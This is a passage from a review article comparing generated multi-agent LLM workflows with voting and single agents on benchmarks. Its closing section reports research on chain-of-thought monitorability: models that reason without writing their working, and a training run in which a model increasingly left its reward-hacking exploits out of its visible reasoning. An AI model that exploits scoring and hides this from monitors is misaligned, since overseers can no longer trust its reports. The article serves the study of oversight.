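| MAS-Orchestra | 25.3% | 63.0% | $910 |
| AFlow | 20.3% | 56.9% | $901 |
| MaAS | 23.4% | 54.5% | $795 |
| MAS-Zero | 15.8% | 33.8% | $9,239 |
| ADAS | 23.6% | 20.2% | $427 |
| Expert-built workflow | 36.1% | 96.5% | $555 |

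(On their project page, Jwalapuram and colleagues give 49.1% for the GPT-5 baseline and 96.7% for the expert workflow.)

A well-chosen workflow can help a lot, but none of the automatic methods found one. DyLAN and MAS-Orchestra gained four to six points over the vote with GPT-5, and DyLAN gained nearly seven with GPT-OSS-120B, at two to five times the cost. The comparison favors the expert, who knew how the problems were built, while the searches had only 16 validation problems to learn from.

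It is less clear how much of the expert workflow's gain comes from having several agents. Python handles the coordination and the final comparison, where a model could make mistakes, and a person supplied the list of steps. The experiment didn't test a single agent that follows the same steps or writes its own Python. Since a short program computed the reference answers, GPT-5 with a code tool might have done just as well alone. Text length probably wasn't the main obstacle, because the average prompt was about 4,300 tokens according to the paper's statistics, although its appendix also mentions a text of over 50,000. With GPT-4o, the expert workflow scored 22.6% and the vote 22.1%, so the workflow's structure didn't make up for the model's repeated errors in reading tables and calculating.

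### One agent against six teams

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten benchmarks of math, reading, coding and instruction following. All of them used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and the same tools within each benchmark. The scores below are averages over three runs on 3,302 questions. The last column shows results from a single run on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark of web browsing and file reading.

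| System | Ten benchmarks | Tokens per question | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 76.65% | 23,700 | 37.6% |
| EvoAgent | 79.70% | 30,000 | 36.4% |
| ChatEval | 74.94% | 103,000 | 38.2% |
| LLM-Debate | 74.69% | 33,000 | 37.0% |
| Jarvis | 69.32% | 8,700 | 46.7% |
| CAMEL | 68.59% | 7,700 | 39.4% |
| AutoGen | 67.89% | 11,600 | 35.8% |

EvoAgent is the only system here that improves itself automatically, and the only one to beat the single agent overall on the ten benchmarks. It evolves the agents' prompts, so its result is little evidence on whether searching for a better topology helps. EvoAgent answered about 101 more questions correctly than the single agent, but 65 of them came from BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles. Without BBH, its lead shrinks from 3.05 points to about 1.2. EvoAgent used fewer tokens than the single agent on BBH, so better instructions or better-formatted answers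 seem more likely than extra computation to explain the gain there. It did worse than the single agent on competition math.

ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent. It scored 22 points higher on following precise instructions, but solved only one or two of 30 problems from the AIME math competition, while the single agent solved 14 or 15. In one run on grade-school math, Fu and colleagues checked the 371 questions where they could identify the first agent's answer. The later discussion corrected six wrong answers and changed 36 right answers to wrong ones.

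The ranking reverses on GAIA. Jarvis, which plans a task and hands out the parts, completed 15 more tasks than the single agent and used fewer tokens. But when Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-32B, all six systems did worse than the single agent. They also tested Claude Code, which creates sub-agents as it works, running GPT-4.1. It completed 66.7% of the tasks and used about 53,000 tokens per task, compared with 460,000 for the single agent. Claude Code has a different runtime and different limits, so its sub-agents may not explain the difference.

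None of these baselines uses voting, and their token budgets differ. CAMEL and Jarvis used about a third as many tokens as the single agent on the ten benchmarks, which may partly explain why they performed worse.

### One model playing every role

When all the agents run on the same model, that model can imitate them in a single conversation. Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, had one model play each role in turn. A program adds the next role's instructions to the conversation, and the model answers with the whole history in its context.

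They prove that running the workflow in a single conversation gives the same results as using separate agents if the tools and the random choices behave identically and every agent sees the same history. The last condition rules out many useful workflows. For example, three independent solvers don't see each other's drafts, but in a single conversation the second solver reads the first one's answer. That could weaken a vote, which depends on the solvers making independent errors.

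The saving comes from the KV cache, the store of intermediate calculations for text that the model has already read. A separate agent has to process the question and all earlier messages again, while a continuing conversation only adds the new part. The researchers also built OneFlow, a variant of AFlow's search in which one model proposes a change and a second revises it to keep the cost down. The table gives the plain averages over six math, coding and reading benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, and the total running cost without the search:

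| Method | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 75.3 | – |
| Vote of five | 73.1 | $4.92 |
| AFlow, separate agents | 78.9 | $6.28 |
| AFlow, one model in all roles | 77.7 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow, separate agents | 79.0 | $2.14 |
| OneFlow, one model in all roles | 79.4 | $1.71 |

Separate agents add nothing to OneFlow's short workflows. AFlow's workflows, however, lost 3.7 points on HotpotQA and 1.2 points on average when one model played all the roles.

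The searched workflows beat the vote here, and OneFlow's did so at less than half the cost. But the vote was suspiciously weak, scoring 37.7% on MATH, 13 points below a single chain of thought, and all methods ran at temperature 0. The researchers also calculated the cache savings for GPT-4o-mini by assuming an ideal cache, rather than measuring them. When they measured speed on their own server with the small model Qwen3-8B, one model playing all the roles was about as fast as separate agents for AFlow's workflow and 12% slower for OneFlow's.

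A single model can't imitate a workflow that combines different models. In a small trial, however, workflows that AFlow designed using both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did no better on most benchmarks than the best workflow that used only one of them.

### Can passing messages add information?

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect little from teams. Call the right answer Y, everything a single agent can read C, and the message that one agent writes for the next M. Since the first agent writes M from C, a standard result called the data processing inequality applies:

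```
I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)
```

I(Y; C) is how much information C carries about the right answer, Y. An agent that has C could write the message M itself and then decide as the second agent would, so the best decision based on C is at least as good as the best one based on M. For example, if the first agent's summary leaves out a date, the second agent can't recover it from the summary.

The argument is correct, but it assumes a model that makes perfect use of its input. By the same reasoning, a chain of thought would be useless, since the model writes it from the question and can't add information to it. Chains of thought help anyway, because a model can't work everything out in one step. Messages between agents could help for the same reason. The inequality also doesn't apply when an agent brings in new information, such as a search result, the output of a program or another model's knowledge.

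Tran and Kiela accept that real models use their context imperfectly, and that the guarantee then fails. They tested the prediction on questions that combine several facts, with four models from 2025 and equal limits on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps and each agent handles one. In the ensemble, a judge picks one of several answers, so it isn't a majority vote. The average scores were:

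| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, no agent can reason properly, and from 500 tokens up the single agent leads on average. Debate and the ensemble almost catch up at 10,000, but the teams used more of the tokens they were allowed. On one of the two benchmarks with Qwen3-30B, the single agent used about 1,300 thinking tokens on average, while debate used about 4,100 and scored slightly lower. The main exception to the single agent's lead is Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder benchmark, where debate beat the standard single agent at every limit, by three to five points from 500 tokens up. Asking the single agent to consider several interpretations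 first usually narrowed that gap. Tran and Kiela also warn that Gemini follows the token limit only roughly.

The researchers tested the assumption of perfect reading by damaging the text the model had to work from, using Qwen3-30B and a limit of 1,000 tokens. The single agent still led when 30% of the words were masked or replaced by random ones, but the sequential team did better at 70%. Deleting words produced no such reversal, and the single agent stayed ahead throughout when the researchers added irrelevant sentences on similar topics.

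According to the paper's appendix, the damage affected the model's own reasoning, not the question. Real models are unlikely to have 70% of their reasoning replaced by random words. The condition with irrelevant sentences is closest to an ordinary long, cluttered context, and the team never performed better in that condition. The experiment supports the theory that a team can have an advantage when a model uses context poorly, but it doesn't show that this happens often in practice.

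### Evidence for teams at equal compute

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. It estimates the computing time of 34 configurations, including the time to move a model's weights through memory, and compares methods at similar budgets. One method was mixture-of-agents, in which several calls answer the question, several more read all the answers and write improved ones, and a last call combines the results.

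On 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, a single chain of thought from Llama 3.1 70B scored 64.3%. Voting reached 68.7%, debate 70.0% and mixture-of-agents 71.4%. Voting stopped improving at about ten samples, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to five parallel calls and four layers. The researchers still recommend voting when the budget is below about three times that of a single call.

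The differences are small for a test of this size, where each score has a margin of error of about three points. Every method answered the same questions, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than that margin suggests. However, mixture-of-agents had more chances of a lucky high score because it has two settings to adjust, while voting has only one. Wunderlich and colleagues point out that similar configurations and a second benchmark show the same pattern, which is more convincing than any single score. Their model dates from 2024, ran in a compressed 4-bit version and was not trained for long reasoning.

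*Beyond Symmetric Agents* reaches the opposite conclusion about debate. Across 23 small models, debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of four tasks, but it had no advantage over a vote over nine answers, and it lost to the vote by 2.3 points on common-sense questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a result between these two, with debate slightly ahead of voting on average and many gains and losses canceling out.

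Teams may help even less when the models are trained for long reasoning. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), ten copies of the reasoning model Qwen3-8B-think changed their answers only 2% to 6% of the time during debate, while ordinary models of similar size did so 42% to 90% of the time. On hard arithmetic problems, debate used 12 times as many tokens as a single agent.

*PACE* provides the broadest evidence, pooling results from multiple studies. In 360 comparisons with baselines that also draw several samples, multi-agent systems scored 5.1 points lower on average and scored higher in only 24%. In 114 comparisons that control for thinking tokens or the number of iterations, they scored 1.2 points lower on average. These averages combine very different tasks. In one of the pooled studies, multi-agent systems did better on financial research that they could divide up, but worse on planning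 and software tasks in which each step depends on the last.

### Newer models

Tests on late-2026 models are still rare, and most compare a team with a single agent, not with a vote. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol plan eight electricity systems, once as a single agent and once as a team, aiming to keep costs low. In five systems the two plans cost the same, and in New York, Mexico and South Africa the team's plan was slightly more expensive.

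The results that favor teams come from comparisons with unequal budgets. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams did better than solo agents but at substantially higher cost. A team that combined strong and weaker models nearly matched an all-strong team for 70% less. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), a study of 28,568 workflows from AFlow searches, reports that workflows of smaller models reached 89% accuracy on a navigation puzzle, compared with 10% for a single attempt by GPT-5.4.

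## What structures does the search find, and do their parts matter?

A generated workflow that scores about as well as a vote may only be taking a vote. Jwalapuram and colleagues investigated this by reading the code of the finished designs and counting the agents and answers each system used. Many designs had fewer working parts than appear in their diagrams.

### Rediscovering the vote

The AFlow searches produced 14 final workflows, using three backbone models on five benchmarks. Seven of them have this structure:

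```
solutions = [call(PROMPT, problem) for i in range(3)]
return ensemble(solutions)
```

Apart from the prompt's wording, this is close to self-consistency with three samples. Four of the seven scored below the ordinary vote over five samples. In the two workflows the paper prints in full, the ensemble step receives the three solutions but not the question, so it can do little more than check whether they agree.

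The setup of the search makes this outcome likely. AFlow makes one small change per round, and in these tests it had only three operators: a plain call, a chain of thought and an ensemble. Adding an ensemble to the blank template takes a single edit, as in the grade-school math search by Zhang and colleagues. Reaching the expert's workflow for the finance problems would take many more edits, and its parts improve the score only when combined. A half-finished version may score no better than the workflow it was edited from, so the search is less likely to build on it.

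The expert's workflow did far better than voting on the finance problems with GPT-5, so voting was not the best structure available. The search could in principle have written the expert's version, because AFlow's workflows are Python programs. Jwalapuram and colleagues used the default settings throughout, and they accept that careful tuning might have led to better designs.

ADAS, whose searches were also unstable, showed a similar tendency. The researchers labeled the patterns in its designs, such as voting, aggregation or verification, and compared the scores. On GPQA-Diamond, designs that included self-consistency averaged 82.2%, 1.3 points above the average of all designs. More specialized forms of coordination made almost no difference. This is weak evidence about any single pattern, because the advantage of self-consistency is also small and the designs differed in other ways.

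### Agents that agree from the start

DyLAN's four agents are supposed to discuss a question and learn from each other, but they all gave the same answer immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5. DyLAN stops the discussion once two-thirds of the agents agree. Stopping early saves money, but in these cases DyLAN works like a unanimous vote, with no disagreement for a discussion to resolve.

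DyLAN with GPT-4o scored 53% on GPQA-Diamond. If the 70% figure holds for that benchmark, the agents agreed at once on a wrong answer for at least 17% of the questions.

The agents' roles didn't help either. For the science questions, the team consisted of a general assistant, a theoretical physicist, a molecular chemist and a cellular biologist. When Jwalapuram and colleagues made all four agents general assistants, accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 53.4% for the original team. That is a difference of less than two questions out of 166, so the roles seem to make no difference, and the test doesn't show that general assistants are better. This is not very surprising, because a role is a paragraph of instructions, and the model knows the same physics whether it is told to be a physicist or a chemist.

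DyLAN's ratings also slightly favored the first agent listed, whatever its role. Since DyLAN uses these ratings to choose a team, the order of the list can affect which agents it keeps.

### A verifier that prefers the top of the list

With GPT-4o, MAS-Zero's verifier picked the first of its nine candidates, a single chain of thought, more than 45% of the time. With GPT-5, the verifier's picks were more spread out, but most were still among the first four candidates, which come from the standard methods. With either model, the five custom designs together supplied less than 15% of the final answers, compared with the 56% expected if the verifier had picked at random.

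The counts alone don't establish Jwalapuram and colleagues' claim that the later agents are "expensive witnesses" with no causal influence on the result. The single chain of thought always comes first, so a preference for the first position looks the same as a preference for that method. Several candidates often give the same answer, so the verifier's choice among them doesn't matter. MAS-Zero also falls back on the first candidate when the verifier crashes, for example because the text is too long, which may have increased that candidate's share. Shuffling the candidates and running the verifier again would separate these explanations.

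### Controllers that don't adapt

With GPT-5, MaAS's controller distributed its choices of operator as follows:

| Operator | GPQA-Diamond | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 24.1% | 74.2% |
| Chain of thought | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| Self-consistency | 14.4% | 4.3% |
| Ensemble | 14.8% | 5.6% |
| Self-refinement | 14.2% | 6.9% |
| Early exit | 11.1% | 3.9% |
| Calls per question | 6.0 | 1.4 |

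On BrowseComp-Plus, the controller mostly made single calls. On GPQA-Diamond, its choices were not far from uniform, which would be 16.7% for each operator.

Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute both results to the training rule that Zhang and colleagues designed for MaAS, in which cost counts for at most a hundredth as much as accuracy. Suppose all four sampled workflows answer correctly, so each gets a quarter of the total score. If one accounts for 70% of the cost and the others for 10% each, the expensive workflow gets a weight of 0.25 − 0.007 = 0.243, and the cheap ones get 0.249. The controller therefore learns almost nothing about which workflow to prefer. Ties like this are common with a model as strong as GPT-5.

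On this account, the small cost term dominated on BrowseComp-Plus because costs there vary widely, and had no effect on GPQA-Diamond because costs there vary little. The paper's cost figures don't fit this well. The training rule depends only on relative costs, and the relative cost gap between a vote and one chain of thought was, if anything, wider on GPQA-Diamond. A simpler explanation for the near-uniform choices is that the controller was barely trained, making only one pass over 32 questions.

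Single calls were also reasonable on BrowseComp-Plus, where voting barely improved on one chain of thought and MaAS outperformed every other automatic method. A controller that weighs accuracy against cost should choose single calls in such cases.

MAS-Orchestra has the opposite problem. It almost never chose a plain chain of thought, even for easy questions. It chose debate for 84.9% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, 79.2% of the harder HLE-Maths questions and 28.9% of the finance problems, and Reflexion, a form of self-refinement, for nearly all the rest. The mix varies by benchmark, so the orchestrator does respond to the kind of task, but it doesn't seem to save effort on easy ones.

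This happens because the training reward ignores cost. If debate is right 91% of the time and a single chain of thought 90%, the orchestrator maximizes its reward by always choosing debate. Jwalapuram and colleagues also used the published orchestrator without training it further, so it could not learn which questions GPT-5 can solve in a single call.

### How to test whether a part matters

Jwalapuram and colleagues propose judging workflows by their *structural fidelity*, meaning how much the agents' assigned roles causally affect the final answer. They don't give a formula, but the natural test is to change one part, rerun the workflow and compare the answers.

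Take a workflow with three solvers and an aggregator, in which solver 1 has the role of a physicist. The full workflow answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. The results of changing it might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Change | Final answers that flip | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, just a second run | 4 | 80% |
| Give solver 1 a generic role | 5 | 81% |
| Remove solver 1 | 9 | 77% |
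| Replace the aggregator with a majority vote | 6 | 78% |
| Remove the aggregator | No answers | 0% |

Four answers flip between two runs of the unchanged workflow, so the five flips after removing the physicist role are no evidence that the role matters. Solver 1 itself may matter more, since a third draft is useful even if its author isn't a physicist. Removing the aggregator is a poor test of its value, because the program then returns nothing. Replacing it with a vote count is more informative, and shows that the model's judgment adds at most a little. With only 100 questions, most of these differences could be luck, so a real test would need more questions or repeated runs.

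The number of answers an agent flips doesn't show whether it improves accuracy. A checker that corrects five answers and spoils five others changes ten answers but leaves accuracy the same. An influential agent can also make the system vulnerable. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that do little of the work but have enough control over the structure to bring down the whole system if attacked.

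In a majority vote, the more often solvers agree, the less any one of them can affect the results. If all three solvers agree on 90 of 100 questions, changing one solver's answers can't change the results on those 90, so that solver can affect at most 10% of the results, however elaborate its role.

Removing one agent at a time can also be misleading if the agents are redundant. Suppose three solvers always give the same answers and are right 80% of the time. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so each seems worthless, yet removing all three leaves no answer. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, handles this by adding the agents in every possible order and averaging what each contributes. The first solver added contributes 80 points and the other two contribute nothing. Each solver comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets 80/3 = 26.7 points. But this average doesn't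 show how a solver's contribution depends on which other agents are present. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that a single fixed number per agent can't account for such interactions.

Removing an agent also changes what later agents read. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that this can distort the estimate, because an aggregator whose prompt was written for three drafts now receives two. The alternative is to keep the agent, replace its message with another it could have sent, and run the rest of the workflow.

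### What happens when agents are removed or replaced

*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments on hand-built teams of GPT-5.4 agents. The tasks were planning in a Minecraft-like game (PlanCraft), office work (WorkBench), research questions (BrowseComp-Plus) and programming. In teams with a coordinator, removing agents made a few roles look very important, above all the coordinator. Changing the agents' backbone model but not their roles made importance look much more evenly spread. Both results are valid, because removing an agent tests whether the team can run without it, while changing its model tests whether it matters which model fills the role.

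On WorkBench, removing the agent that seemed most dispensable raised the success rate by 3.5 points and cut token use by 26.5%. Two agents on that team had the same role, and the second added nothing. But on BrowseComp-Plus, even the first removal lowered the success rate, and removing more agents hurt performance considerably on every benchmark. So the parts of a hand-built team often matter. The evidence that the parts of generated workflows don't matter is less direct, because it comes mostly from counting agreements and choices, with the swap of DyLAN's roles as the main exception.

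Running every variant takes a lot of compute, so some researchers instead ask a language model to predict what would happen without a given agent. Lu and colleagues found these predictions wrong in 30% to 52% of the PlanCraft cases. In most errors, the model predicted success but the real run failed, and stronger models weren't consistently more accurate.

An agent's value also depends on the goal. In a team of medical agents running on GPT-5-mini, replacing the model behind the specialist slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the score on medical ethics by 6 points. Replacing the models of three agents raised the ethics score by 4 points without hurting accuracy, while removing three agents lowered it by 4.6. Changes in the ethics score would not affect a search that optimizes only accuracy.

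### 28,568 workflows from discarded rounds

An AFlow search tests about 20 workflows and keeps only one. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* examined all of them to find which features go with high scores. The researchers used puzzles whose answers a program can check, such as Sudoku, mazes and ciphers. GPT-5.4 designed the workflows, and two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, ran them without tools and with at most 20 calls per puzzle.

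The 1,701 completed searches covered 30 puzzles and produced 34,020 candidate workflows, of which 1,031 didn't run. The researchers then dropped four sliding-tile puzzles that no workflow solved, which left 28,568 workflows from 1,465 searches on 26 puzzles.

They replaced AFlow's usual operators with six ways of organizing agents. In one, isolated solvers work in parallel and an aggregator merges their answers. In another, agents take turns adding to a shared document. The other four are a single-agent chain, debate, debate with a coordinator, and parallel solving with a coordinator.

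To find patterns in the results, a language model repeatedly rewrote a program that extracts features from the code and prompts and predicts each workflow's score. After 300 such trials, the researchers tested the most promising features on searches that they had held back. They kept all workflows from one search together when they split the data, since these are edited copies of each other. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.05 is five percentage points:

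| Feature of the workflow | Median difference, training searches | Median difference, held-out searches | Held-out puzzles with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with isolated solvers | −0.036 | −0.045 | 4 of 12 |
| Uses a shared document | +0.072 | +0.135 | 6 of 10 |
| Prompts longer than the median | +0.073 | +0.118 | 6 of 13 |
| More placeholders than the median | +0.102 | +0.059 | 7 of 13 |

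Placeholders are slots in a prompt that the program fills with the question or earlier outputs. These comparisons cover only the 13 puzzles on which a workflow's features predicted its score better than chance.

In the tests by Jwalapuram and colleagues, half of AFlow's final workflows used the structure that had the negative effect, isolated solvers followed by an aggregator. But the puzzle study put this structure at a disadvantage, because all solvers ran at temperature 0 and the example in the designer's instructions gives three of them the same prompt. The aggregator then gets little more than three copies of one draft, as with voting at temperature 0.

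The shared document has a median effect of +0.072 across all 13 puzzles in the training searches and +0.135 across ten puzzles in the held-out searches, where the other three had too few suitable workflows. The difference comes from which puzzles are included, since the training median on the same ten is +0.138. The figure for all 13 puzzles is therefore a better summary.

The +0.135 advantage is over all workflows without a shared document, although the abstract presents it as an advantage over debate. In a direct comparison, workflows with a shared document averaged 0.23 and those with debate averaged 0.18. The shared-document workflows also cost about twice as much to run ($0.25 versus $0.13 per set of 20 puzzles), because every agent has to read a growing document. Higher spending alone doesn't explain their better scores, because parallel solving with a coordinator cost almost as much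 ($0.24) but averaged only 0.16.

Features of the code explained 52% of the variation in scores on the validation searches, and adding features of the prompts raised this to 64%. Structure alone explains less than 52%, because the predictor was also given each puzzle's type and difficulty, and some puzzles are much easier than others. The result still fits the ablations of MASS and MaAS, in which better prompts contributed at least as much as better connections.

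### Why these differences may not be effects

The researchers describe their estimates as observational. GPT-5.4 chose which workflows got long prompts or shared documents while trying to raise the score, rather than assigning them at random, so workflows with these features may also have others that raise it.

The round of the search is one such thing. Later workflows descend from the best earlier ones, so they tend to score higher. If their prompts also tend to be longer, length will appear to help even if it has no effect:

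| | Short prompts | Long prompts | Score, whatever the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early rounds | 80 workflows | 20 workflows | 0.10 |
| Late rounds | 20 workflows | 80 workflows | 0.20 |
| Average score | 0.12 | 0.18 | |

In this invented example, workflows with long prompts score 0.06 higher on average, although length makes no difference within any round. The researchers knew that the round predicts the score, and they removed the round number from the data after an early version of their automated analysis used it as a feature. This stops the analysis from using the number directly, but prompt length can still stand in for it.

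The comparisons also seem to combine results from the easy, medium and hard versions of each puzzle, and from both of the smaller models. If the designer used shared documents more often for easy versions, the documents would seem more helpful than they are. A real experiment would add or remove only the feature being tested in existing workflows, then rerun them on the same puzzles.

### Comparing workflows with a single attempt

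On some puzzles, workflows of the smaller models did far better than one attempt by GPT-5.4:

| Puzzle | One GPT-5.4 attempt | Reported workflow mean | Mean of all workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation from written directions | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Magic square | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Stack permutation | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Sudoku | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Zebra logic puzzle | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

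The paper compares GPT-5.4 with the "workflow mean" in the third column, but another table gives much lower averages over all workflows. The higher figures may be averages of the best workflow from each search. GPT-5.4's single attempt beats the lower averages on 17 of the 26 puzzles. Those averages include many poor designs, and the workflows ran on weaker models, so this doesn't show that a well-chosen workflow is worse than GPT-5.4.

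The workflows also had much more compute. GPT-5.4 had one call per puzzle, while a workflow could use 20, and the search that found it could use up to 8,000. The search scored its candidates on the same 20 puzzles each time, so the best scores are partly luck. On the navigation puzzle, GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.4-mini (0.10 versus 0.15), which suggests that something other than reasoning ability, perhaps the answer format, held back the single attempts. A much fairer test of what the structure adds would be to give GPT-5.4-mini one of the winning prompts and take a vote over 20 answers sampled at a higher temperature.

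## Is a generated workflow easier to follow than a model's written reasoning?

Even a workflow that amounts to a vote leaves a record that one long answer doesn't, because its calls have separate inputs and outputs. How much that helps depends on what a reader wants to know. One question is which steps ran and what each of them saw. Another is what each step contributed to the answer. A third is whether the text inside a step reflects how the model reached its output. "Transparent" can refer to any of the three, and the answers differ for a single chain of thought, a vote of five, and the small workflow with three solvers, an aggregator and a checker:

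| | One chain of thought | Vote of five | Small workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which steps ran, and what did each see? | One call, whose "steps" are sentences in a single text | Five calls that saw only the question | Five calls, with the exact input and output of each |
| What did each step contribute? | Unclear without altering the text and running the rest again | Exact, by recounting the votes | Unclear wherever a model merges or judges the drafts |
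| Does the text reflect how the model got there? | Uncertain | Uncertain, but the count ignores the reasoning | Uncertain in every call |

A solver's contribution is easiest to see in the vote. If five solvers split 3–2 on a yes/no question, any one of the three in the majority could have reversed the result by switching, whereas at 4–1 no single solver could. In the workflow, a model reads the drafts and writes the answer, so finding out what solver 2 contributed requires new runs with its draft changed, as in the tests of structural fidelity.

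### What the code and the trace guarantee

A workflow's steps and inputs are easier to follow because ordinary software runs the steps and sets what each one receives. The aggregator can use only its prompt and whatever its model learned in training. If the final answer contains a date that appears in solver 2's draft and nowhere else in the prompt, the date came from solver 2 or from the model's own knowledge. A single chain of thought has no such limits on its inputs, since every new word can depend on all the text before it.

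Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) deliberately use these boundaries in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*. They build workflows from "pseudo-tools", which look like ordinary tools but call a language model on a restricted part of the context. Each has a declared list of inputs and a declared output type, so a reader knows in advance what information a step can use and what kind of result it will return.

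A trace can still lack the model's reasoning, which is the text a reader most wants. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed vendors' documentation as of May 2026 and found that OpenAI's reasoning models return a summary of their reasoning and a count of the tokens used, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic offers full, summarized and omitted reasoning, and its Fable and Mythos models omit it by default. A workflow running on one of these models with default settings would record five prompts and five outputs, with no reasoning in between. If the prompt also asks for an explanation, the model writes it for the reader after the hidden reasoning.

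Completeness also makes traces long. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of AI agents doing research, which generated almost 13 million tokens. Its software arranges such a run on a timeline, has a model label what the agents were doing, and links each label to the original text. The paper warns that using a model to interpret transcripts gives the human evaluators a lot of freedom in the analysis, which can make it hard to reproduce. A small workflow's trace is short enough to read without a model's help, but MAS-Zero's might not be, since it makes roughly 80 calls per question. If each call produced 500 words, checking one answer would mean reading 40,000.

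### AFlow's tree as a design history

AFlow's search tree records how the workflow developed, while a trace covers only one run. A chain of thought has no such history. In the grade-school math search, for example, a reader can find the edit that introduced the rule requiring a bare number and the gain that followed it.

The only reason the tree gives for keeping an edit is that the score went up. It doesn't show whether the bare number improved the reasoning or just suited the scoring program. Whether an edit is labelled a success can also depend on luck, since the MATH search recorded the same edit once as a success and twice as a failure. In one of their searches, Kumar and colleagues use a somewhat stricter rule. They accept an edit if it raises accuracy on the training questions, or if it leaves that accuracy unchanged and raises accuracy on a separate set. The rule still accepts an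 edit that gets one more training question right by chance.

MAS-Zero also logs its designs and the feedback on them. It has no labelled answers, so the log contains no measured gains, and the reasons given for each revision are the meta-agent's opinions. These reasons help readers follow what the meta-agent tried, but they are a kind of written reasoning and no more reliable than any other.

### How far can written reasoning be trusted?

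In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for misbehavior can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. A few months earlier, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had recommended investing in such monitoring alongside existing safety methods. It also warned that monitorability may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

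In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about what their reasoning should contain. This is somewhat reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning on request would presumably also struggle to hide something from a monitor. The ability to follow such instructions, called controllability, rose with model size but fell with further training and longer thinking.

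The most relevant recent study is *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* by Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), a different OpenAI team. They examined controllability and how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning. They found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability, so the March result evidently doesn't hold for every kind of training. They also found that models reason better without writing when the base model has lower perplexity and with some changes of architecture.

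Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Pretraining mainly aims to lower perplexity, so the finding implies that ordinary progress makes written reasoning less necessary. Wang, Low and colleagues call their two measures imperfect because neither directly tests whether a chain of thought leaves something out. They still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

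*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post by draganover (2026), collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. The post adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. This allows the model to do more computation per word without writing any of it as text.

Drawing on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) also reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the institute's tests showed that GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models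 had only managed problems that would take about six minutes. OpenAI's system card, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, also reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than earlier models' did.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less complete account of what it does. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a result from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, about a small training run in which the reasoning text affected the score. Among cases where the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, the share in which its reasoning didn't mention the exploit rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning wasn't scored, the model kept mentioning exploits about as often as before. AFlow and MAS-Zero don't train the backbone model, so they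 can't cause this effect, but it will be present if their backbone was trained this way.

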